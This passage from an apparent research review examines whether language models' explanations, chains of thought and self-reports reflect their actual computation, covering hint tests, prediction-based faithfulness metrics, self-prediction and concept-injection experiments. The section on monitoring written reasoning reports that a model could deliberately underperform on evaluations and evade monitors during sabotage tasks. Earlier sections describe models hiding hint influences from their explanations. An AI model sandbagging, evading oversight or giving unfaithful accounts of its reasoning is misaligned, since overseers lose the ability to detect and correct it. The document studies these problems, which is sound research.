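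The acknowledgement rates from 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that models became much more open. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39 percent in the earlier test and 74.8 percent in Young's, but Young's hints were blunter, the judge that read the reasoning applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed between the studies. The choice of judge alone can change the rate substantially. For Qwen3.5-27B, one judge found acknowledgements in 68.3 percent of cases, while a procedure that began with a keyword search found them in 98.9 percent. Comparisons between models in the same experiment are therefore more informative than any single rate.

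The rate also depends on which cases researchers count. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models mentioned hints spontaneously in 20.7 percent of 1,908 trials. Trials were counted whether or not the hint influenced the answer, and a model that ignored a hint had little reason to mention it. When asked afterwards, the models said in 99.4 percent of trials that they had noticed the hint. But a model asked about a hint can find it by rereading the prompt, so this doesn't show that it had used the hint.

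### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model reads it while writing the answer. Chatbot users may see only the final response, which often leaves out what the reasoning contained. With a simple keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 11.8 percent of cases where the hint influenced the answer, the model mentioned it in neither place.

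A final response might omit the hint simply because nobody asked about it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain their answers. They first requested lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, that nearly always included Einstein. They then inserted an instruction to avoid Einstein into the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it. The instruction came with either a blatant reason ("I hate human") or a mild one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Afterwards they asked the model why its list didn't mention Einstein.

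| Model | Blatant reason: item still listed | Blatant reason: disclosed | Mild reason: item still listed | Mild reason: disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted sentence, the expected item appeared in more than 99 percent of lists, so the reasoning influenced the answers. The models' explanations usually gave some other reason, such as diversity of scientific fields.

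The disclosure rates are somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues asked their question after every run, including those where the item was still on the list. Among lists without the item, DeepSeek-R1 may have disclosed the mild reason up to 63 percent of the time and the blatant reason at most 7 percent. Developers train chatbots not to say that they hate people, so the low rate for the blatant reason may not carry over to reasons that a model would normally write itself.

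Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that we shouldn't expect a model's explanations of its own answers to be accurate. When a user asks for one, the model runs again, predicting one word after another as it did when it wrote the answer. The explanation is therefore more generated text, with no special authority about how the model produced the answer. Sarkar calls it an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe. For example, a New York lawyer whose brief cited invented court cases had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. Sarkar thinks exoplanations can still help users question an answer, as long as the software warns them that it isn't explaining its own behaviour.

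Sarkar concludes that an explanation can't reflect how the model produced its answer if the model has no access to information about that process. But a transformer has some access, because while it writes the explanation, its attention modules can draw on the activations at earlier positions in the text, including those where it computed the answer. Experiments can test whether models use this information, for example by altering a model's activations and asking it what changed.

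An explanation could also be right without such access. If a model has learned to treat age as important in heart disease, that may influence both its diagnosis and its explanation of it. Sarkar contrasts exoplanations with LIME and SHAP, which people calculate from the model's behaviour. Yet SHAP scores predicted changes in a model's output about as well as guessing, so an explanation's origin doesn't determine how useful it is.

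### Predicting answers to changed questions

Other researchers measure whether explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this method on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question, such as whether a certain patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
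2. The researchers pick a similar question, usually a real record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts how the original model will answer the second question.
4. The predictor tries again after reading the explanation.

If $A_0$ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and $A_1$ the share with it, the normalised gain is

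$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

This metric gives the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes, after subtracting any new errors it causes. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised the predictor's accuracy from 74.0 to 81.4 percent, a net removal of about 28 percent of its errors (7.4 of 26 percentage points).

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the gain over five predictors. It was positive for all 18 models, ranging from 11.0 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B, which has only 600 million parameters, to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 3 4B is also small, but its gain was slightly higher than GPT-5.2's 34.7 percent. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

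Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' bias toward predicting that the answer would change. For example, when the original model's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8 percent of the time without an explanation and 20.4 percent with one. The two strongest predictors made fewer such mistakes even without explanations, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

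Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that models' explanations also made human participants more accurate and more confident when predicting the models' behavior. How much the explanations helped depended on how the researchers constructed the changed questions.

Even with the best explanations, nearly two thirds of the errors remained. Some errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 91.0 percent, compared with the 34.9 percent achieved with the model's explanations.

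The value of explanations also varied greatly by subject. The average gain was 42.8 percent for diabetes but only 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was $-30.4$ percent, so predictors did better without its explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

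Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. The definition includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation too, so some of these explanations may only have failed to help. In the income dataset, misleading explanations were more common when the person's education changed, but not when sex, race or age did. This is some evidence that the failures in that dataset weren't mainly due to models leaving a social bias out of their explanations.

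### Explanations from other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if it came from a different model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains, averaged over three models from each family. (The differences come from unrounded figures.)

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
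|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations did better than those by other models in every family, even when the other model was more capable. But explanations by other models still provided 88 to 95 percent of the gain. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar in people. Observers who only read about a situation gave much the same reasons for the participants' behaviour as the participants themselves. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often base such reports on shared ideas about what usually causes behaviour, rather than on observing their own minds.

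Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to privileged access. A model's own chain of thought can't be the only source of the advantage, because the advantage remained when they switched off reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. But the outside models had very little evidence about the target model. Each one explained its own answer, and that answer was all it shared with the target.

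In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation was mainly the employee's short time in the job, while Claude's was low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the employee had more education and a longer time in the job, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors got the model's answer right when given its own explanation and wrong when given the other model's. So the explanation contained something specific to the model that wrote it, but an outsider who had seen a few hundred of that model's answers might have noticed the same thing. A fairer test of privileged access would train the outsider on such answers, as experiments on self-prediction do.

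### Why the tests disagree

Suppose a model approves loans for anyone who earns at least $40,000, and also for anyone whose application contains a note saying the bank manager favours it. It approves an applicant who earns $35,000 and has such a note, and explains that it normally requires $40,000 but made an exception. This explanation would fail a hint test because it leaves out the note. But if only one application in 100 has a note, a reader could use the explanation to predict at least 99 percent of the model's decisions. The explanation "I followed the note" would pass the hint test but wouldn't help a reader predict the decisions on the other 99 applications.

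Similarly, the questions Mayne and colleagues used contain no planted hints, so their gains don't show whether a model would disclose one.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests often misclassify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They took chains of thought that had failed a hint test and replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent for one small model, so the reasoning sometimes affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

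They also measured how the hint acted through the reasoning. Let $x$ be the question without the hint, $c$ the reasoning the model wrote for it, and $c_h$ the reasoning it wrote when the hint was there. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the effect of the reasoning is the average of

$$p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

The hint is absent from both terms, so any difference must come from the reasoning. For a hint from a professor, the effect was clearly above zero in all three small models tested. The reasoning had passed on the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. A reader would see an argument that did affect the answer, but wouldn't know that the professor's opinion had shaped the argument.

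In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava let models try repeatedly. Gemma 3 4B had a close to 90 percent chance of mentioning the professor hint in at least one of 16 chains of thought. The researchers take this as evidence that the model often leaves the hint out for brevity. But a model that mentions the hint only 13 percent of the time would have an 89 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts, and users normally see just one attempt. Extra attempts hardly increased the small models' chance of mentioning the other two kinds of hint. The language model that checked for mentions was also unreliable and found only 31 percent of them. However, the results of the first experiment held up when the researchers excluded every case that contained any of the hint's words.

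Prediction tests also have weaknesses. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a classifier would label texts. On several datasets, the predictors were right more than 70 percent of the time when given only the category names, apparently because they classified the texts themselves. Explanations changed few of their predictions. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, explanations that linked dentists to teeth and dentistry produced the same score as explanations that mentioned scholarship and professors. Mayne and colleagues subtract the score the predictor gets without an explanation, so its own knowledge doesn't count as a gain. But a small gain may still mean that the predictor failed to use a good explanation.

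Explanations may also be less helpful for behaviour that nobody expected. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched for such behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. When the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. They then asked a predictor whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone.

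This doesn't contradict the positive results of Mayne and colleagues, who tested models' own explanations rather than tools that read activations. The tasks were also very different. A diagnosis usually depends on a few features in the patient's record, so a plausible reason has a good chance of being right, whereas few people would guess that a coding mistake depends on the names of two parameters.

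### Monitoring written reasoning

A chain of thought can leave out many influences on a model's answer and still be useful for monitoring the model for misconduct, as long as it shows signs of misconduct when misconduct occurs. Researchers call the property of showing these signs monitorability.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks.

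These findings come mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and its other evaluations suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. It still concluded that auditors need methods besides reading the chain of thought.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times and so allow more computation between one written word and the next. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

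## Does a model know more about itself than an outside observer does?

A model can describe itself correctly without special knowledge of itself. If someone asks a chatbot whether it makes mistakes when multiplying long numbers, it may answer yes because its training data included the fact that language models do. Another model could give the same correct answer about it, so accuracy alone doesn't show privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger. People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to rely on their expression, their words or a physiological measurement.

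Researchers test for privileged access by comparing a model's reports about itself with an outsider's reports about the same model. The result depends on what evidence the outsider gets. Mayne and colleagues found that models had a small advantage over outsiders that had seen only one of the model's answers. Other experiments have given the outsider thousands of answers, or the model's activations.

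### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced a comparison that much later work has followed. It defines a model as knowing a fact through introspection if the model reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o" probably fails this test because the training data are likely to contain it. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" fails if the training data included a lot of negative feedback on such answers, but might pass otherwise.

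Binder and colleagues asked models about properties of their own hypothetical answers. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" and is asked for the second character of its answer, the right reply is "u". They asked for a property because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the word "hypothetical" and just complete the sentence. They also asked whether the answer would be an even number, or whether it would favour the option that brings in more money. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

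At first the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common reply. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other, using the same number of examples. On new kinds of prompts, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent, while Llama 3.1 70B predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 percent of the time. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 percent of the time.

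Testing both directions makes it possible to separate self-knowledge from general ability. If $s_{AB}$ is model $A$'s score when it predicts model $B$, the average self-advantage is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{AA}+s_{BB})-(s_{AB}+s_{BA})\big].$$

If one model is better at the task or easier to predict, this adds the same amount to both sums and cancels out. For Llama and GPT-4o, the advantage is about 15 percentage points.

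Giving the outsider more data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples. The self-trained models were trained only on their own most likely answers, but on one task Llama also predicted roughly how often it gave each of its less likely answers. The average difference between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points, compared with 21.3 for the outsider.

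A model could have memorised facts about itself during this training. To check, Binder and colleagues changed the self-trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. If it had been relying on memorised facts, its predictions would have matched its old answers more often than its new ones. On prompts where its answer had changed, they matched the new answer 35.4 percent of the time and the old one 21.7 percent.

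Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. In a single pass through its layers, the model would first compute "Fuji" and then the word's second letter. The researchers didn't look for this process inside the models, but it would explain some of the failures. The models couldn't beat simple guessing when asked about a property of a long answer, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, perhaps because one pass can compute a word but probably not a whole story.

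Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions were 74.5 percent accurate, and GPT-4o's were 76.5 percent accurate. An outsider may be able to learn a general habit like this from examples. Binder and colleagues also admit that the tasks on which the models succeeded have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know how a model would answer a prompt can give it the prompt.

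### Comparing a model with its near twins

Different companies trained Llama and GPT-4o on different data. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model might predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. Someone who assumes that other people share their tastes will be right about a twin more often than about a stranger, without examining their own mind. A fair comparison should therefore use an outside observer as similar to the target model as possible.

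They tested 21 models with public weights, ranging from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some of these differed only in the random weights they started from. The materials were pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, like "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". For each pair $(S_1, S_2)$, a model's internal preference is

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. Song and colleagues then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it preferred one reply to the other. If it consults its own knowledge when it replies, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match a near twin's.

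They found no sign of this. Most models got the grammar right by both measures, but the two measures agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 294 pairs that models disagreed about, similarity between two models predicted how well one model's replies matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing detectable. An experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result.

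*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that this conclusion depends on null results, and an experiment can miss a real effect. It also suggests that models may use different knowledge to judge sentences than to produce them, somewhat like comprehension and production in people. If so, a model could judge grammar correctly without reporting its own probabilities. The results are compatible with Binder's, since Song and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models and Binder's models did poorly before fine-tuning.

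### Guessing the temperature

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each word, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) counts an accurate report of an internal state as introspection if the state helped to cause the report. In the paper's example, a Gemini model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges from the sentence whether its temperature is high or low. A correct answer counts as introspection because the temperature affects the sentence and the sentence affects the answer.

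In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think this definition is too weak. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the system's internal states than any process a third party could use with no more computation.

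They repeated the experiment with four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. The models wrote factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second test, models judged the temperature used to generate their own sentences and other models' sentences. They did no better than chance on either, and no better on their own than on others'.

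Temperature, however, is unusually hard for a model to detect. The setting takes effect after the network has computed its probabilities, so the activations don't record it directly. A model could detect it only indirectly, for instance if the text so far contained many words that it had given low probabilities. The experiment refutes one claimed example of introspection but provides little evidence about whether models can introspect on states that the activations do record.

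Under the stricter definition, whether a model has privileged access can depend entirely on whether the outsider may run it. Anyone allowed to run Binder's models could learn how they answer a prompt by giving them the prompt. This takes about as much computation as asking them how they would answer, and is more reliable. Taken literally, the definition would therefore exclude Binder's result, although Song and colleagues cite it as evidence of privileged self-access.

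### Trained-in habits and preferences

Some self-reports concern lasting habits rather than single answers. Song, Mahowald and Hu describe an example from *Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), in which models were fine-tuned to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code. The models could then describe the habit, with statements like "The code I write is insecure". Such a report could help a user who has never seen the training examples, but it doesn't meet Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection, because a reader of those examples could reach the same conclusion. They distinguish introspection from "out-of-context reasoning", in which a model works out something that its training data imply.

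Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report how much weight they give to different considerations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 people, each choosing between two options, such as two condos or two refrigerators, based on five attributes. For each person, they drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. One person might, for example, give a condo's size a weight of 80 and its age a weight of −30. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices that followed from the weights, but never showed the models the weights.

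The models learned the preferences well. The weights that best explained their new choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, in a separate conversation where they couldn't see their own choices. The reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove the choices, so they accounted for 25 to 30 percent of the variation in those weights. Models without the training couldn't guess the weights from common sense, and their reports had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01 with them.

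A second round of fine-tuning, on examples of accurate reports, raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for preferences that weren't among those examples. It also improved reports about preferences the models had before either round, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The models had therefore learned something more general than a list of answers. A finding by Atkinson and colleagues, summarised in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), may explain how. They found that fine-tuning moves information about which feature mattered to earlier layers, where the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words can use it.

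Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the first round of training might also have stored facts about the model's preferences, which the model later retrieved without monitoring any decision. The model also doesn't have exclusive access to these weights. The researchers estimated them by fitting a formula to the model's choices, and any outsider who can collect enough choices could do the same. Asking the model gives less accurate estimates but takes much less effort.

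### Models trained to explain their own activations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether a model can learn to describe what happens inside it, and whether it does this better than an outsider with the same training. They used three tasks, with correct answers that came from existing interpretability methods:

- **Describing features.** The explainer receives a direction in the target's activations and describes the kind of text that activates it. The correct answers were labels for features from sparse autoencoders, which an automatic method had written and the website Neuronpedia had published.
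- **Predicting the effect of changed activations.** The target reads "Paris is the capital of", and a program replaces some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the target's answer changes, and to what. Li and colleagues obtained the correct answers by making the replacements.
- **Predicting the effect of removing a hint.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint. The explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint, and the researchers ran the target again to find out.

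In the first two tasks, a program inserts the target's activations into the explainer's input as if they were a word. In the hint task, the explainer receives only text.

The target in the first task was Llama 3.1 8B, and a language model graded how well each description matched the label. Li and colleagues also tested the explainers on whole lists of activations, which weren't in the explainers' training data. They scored the resulting descriptions by how well these predicted activations, as OpenAI had done for its neuron explanations. The table gives both scores on a scale up to 100.

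| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target did much better than Qwen on whole activations, but no better than Llama 3 8B, an earlier version with the same design and similar training data. Song, Mahowald and Hu recommend using this kind of closely related model as the outside observer. Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer's performance depends on how similar its activations are to the target's. Llama 3 8B's were about 97 percent similar by one measure, while Qwen's were almost completely unrelated.

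The larger Llama needed a converter because its lists of activations are twice as long. With a converter that started from random numbers, it scored only 63.9 on features and 12.6 on whole activations. The table shows its scores with a converter that Li and colleagues had first trained to match the two models' activations.

The labels were often poor. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest grade. The explainer was clearly wrong in only about 27 percent of them, while over 40 percent got the low grade because the label was vague or wrong. For example, one feature responded to phrases like "rather than". Its label mentioned computational processes, but the explainer correctly described it as a feature for comparisons and contrasts.

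For the other two tasks, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to explain themselves and each other. Averaging over both directions, as for Binder's models, gives these results:

| Task | Explaining itself | Explaining the other | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers (Binder and colleagues) | 49.0% | 34.2% | 14.8 points |
| Changed activations (Li and colleagues) | 56.3% | 47.9% | 8.4 points |
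| Removed hint (Li and colleagues) | 73.6% | 57.4% | 16.2 points |

Without training, Qwen answered questions about itself correctly only 5.0 percent of the time when they concerned changed activations and 8.9 percent when they concerned removed hints. It said that removing the hint would change its answer in 8.6 percent of cases, but removing it did change the answer on two thirds of the test questions. This resembles the hint experiments in which models rarely mentioned what had influenced them.

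The advantage on changed activations comes only partly from reading the activations. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen without showing it the inserted activations, it still got 59.9 percent right about itself, compared with 64.0 percent when it saw them. Llama, which did see the activations, got 54.1 percent right about Qwen. More than half of Qwen's lead over Llama therefore came from something other than seeing the activations, perhaps its tendency to answer the questions as the target does.

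Self-explanation also needs less training data. With labels for 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8 percent of the full set, Llama reached about 54 points for describing its own features, which was 71 percent of its final score. Qwen, describing the same features, reached about 25 points, only 35 percent of its own lower final score. This could save researchers a lot of work producing labels.

Li and colleagues admit that their method isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. They fine-tune a copy of the target model to explain the unchanged original, and the fine-tuning changes how the copy behaves, so the model that writes the explanations differs from the one they describe. Binder and colleagues avoided this difference by testing the model's predictions about its own behavior after self-prediction training. Li and colleagues prefer their arrangement because people want explanations of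 the models they already have.

### Does sharing a representational space count as introspection?

Singh and colleagues argue that results like these don't demonstrate introspection. They say introspection requires the report to depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone, and the model to represent something about those states, not merely use them. They illustrate the second requirement with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large. The rule may be right every time, but it doesn't need to represent activations as activations.

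Singh and colleagues re-examined studies that had claimed models can introspect. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, models read sentences about right and wrong behaviour and learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were just judging the behaviour. To test this, they scrambled the moral labels used to define the direction in the activations, so that the direction no longer matched the sentences' meaning. The models' accuracy fell nearly to what they would get by always guessing the most common label. In a version of the task without moral labels, a simple classifier did at least as well as the models, even though it saw only the codes for the words, before any layer had processed them.

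In another study, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had models predict how strongly their answers would stick to a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Choosing from three labels, Llama 3 70B was right 46 percent of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48 percent. A classifier given only the initial codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did better, with 50 percent for Llama and 57 percent for Gemma.

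Singh and colleagues also tested models that seemed able to detect when researchers had altered their activations. In some added trials, the researchers left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. The models often reported altered activations in these trials too, and they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart when given both options. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

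These experiments show that some tasks can be solved without privileged access, but Singh and colleagues don't claim to have shown that models lack it. They didn't repeat the experiments by Li and colleagues, and their objection to that work is theoretical. They argue that a model already computes with its own activations, so a copy of it can use them immediately, whereas an outsider must first learn to translate them. The copy's advantage therefore follows from the design of the experiment and doesn't require a special process for self-examination. Similarly, people can read their own shorthand more easily than a stranger can, but this doesn't require insight into their own minds.

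The feature results fit this objection very well. If the advantage comes from compatible activations, a near twin should do as well as the target and a better converter should help a larger outsider, and both happened. Even if this advantage isn't introspection, a researcher who needs descriptions of a million features can still get them more cheaply by training a copy of the target than by training Qwen. Anyone with the target's weights can have this advantage, because they can make the copy.

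The objection doesn't explain the hint results as easily, because there the explainer received no activations to translate. A copy of Qwen may do well because it can work out which answer it would choose without the hint, which is the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access, but say that it doesn't require the model to represent its own states. The practical advantage is small here because removing the hint and running the target again gives the right answer every time.

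### More capable outsiders

On several of these tests, a more capable outsider explained a model less well than the model explained itself, the opposite of what Hayek's argument suggested. GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B's answers much less accurately than Llama 70B did, even with the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B described the 8B model's activations less accurately than the 8B model did, although the 70B model has almost nine times as many parameters. A decoder that starts as a copy of its target, as in the work on activation oracles, has the same kind of advantage.

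Capability still helps when the explainer's activations are close enough to the target's. With Gemma 2 9B as the target, a copy of the target scored 43.5 on describing features, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.5. The Instruct version of Gemma, which has extra training in following instructions, scored higher than the copy, at 57.1, even though it was an outsider by Li's definition.

For behaviour that matters to users, there may be no self-advantage. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict how changes to real users' prompts would alter a model's behaviour. Each model was trained on data about itself and, separately, on the same kind of data about the other. Training improved the predictions considerably, but the outside model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did. Li and colleagues had found a large self-advantage with nearly the same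 pair of models. The results may differ because Li and colleagues' target only had to choose a letter from A to D, while responses to real prompts are usually too long to simulate in one pass. Barez and colleagues conclude from the mixed evidence that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

These results show that a more capable explainer can do worse than a less capable one that resembles the target. They don't refute Hayek's claim about complete explanations, because every explanation in these tests was partial. The outsiders also worked under restrictions that a real investigator might not have. No experiment tested a much stronger model that could run the target without limit, change its activations and also use a copy of it as a tool. Such an outsider would have nearly everything that gave the target its advantage,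 and its greater ability might then make it the better explainer.

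## Can a model detect changes to its own internal states?

Some experimenters change a model's activations while it is running and ask it whether it detects a change. The prompt is the same with or without the change, so the model can't infer the right answer from the text. Anthropic announced such results in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*, and Lindsey (2026) describes them in full in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

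### Injecting a concept

The method, called concept injection, works as follows:

1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for many other words leaves a list of numbers, $v$, that represents bread.
2. A new prompt, which doesn't mention bread, explains that researchers can inject thoughts into the model's activations. It asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
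3. From just before the question until the end of the reply, a program adds $v$ to the residual stream at the same layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. In control trials the program adds nothing.

A correct reply is good evidence only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions the concept, so that it has to get the information from its activations. Once a model has written a sentence about oceans, it can reread the sentence and conclude that something is pushing it toward oceans, as any other reader could. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres. Lindsey doesn't count such replies as successes. Ordinary self-descriptions aren't good evidence either, because the model may have learned them from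 its training data.

Adding the activations for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model asked what it is thinking about might answer "bread" without having detected anything unusual. To answer "yes" to the yes-or-no question after an injection and "no" in the control trials, the model has to respond to the presence of the injection.

The model has an advantage only over people who see just the text. A researcher with access to its internal states could detect every injection by comparing the activations with those from an unaltered run.

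### How often Claude models noticed

Lindsey tested nine Claude models. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable, did best, detecting and correctly naming the concept in about 20 percent of trials. That is a best case, because Lindsey chose the most effective layer and strength after trying many. None of the nine claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent, still far below 20 percent. Among the other seven models, more capable ones didn't reliably do better.

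Opus 4.1 detected injections best when they were made about two thirds of the way through the network. Injections in later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without first reporting an injected thought. The model usually missed weak injections, while strong ones dominated its replies. After a strong injection of "dust", it claimed to see a speck of dust, and still stronger injections often produced garbled text. At strengths in between, it could deny the injection while showing its effects: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

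Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors added to the activations had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials.

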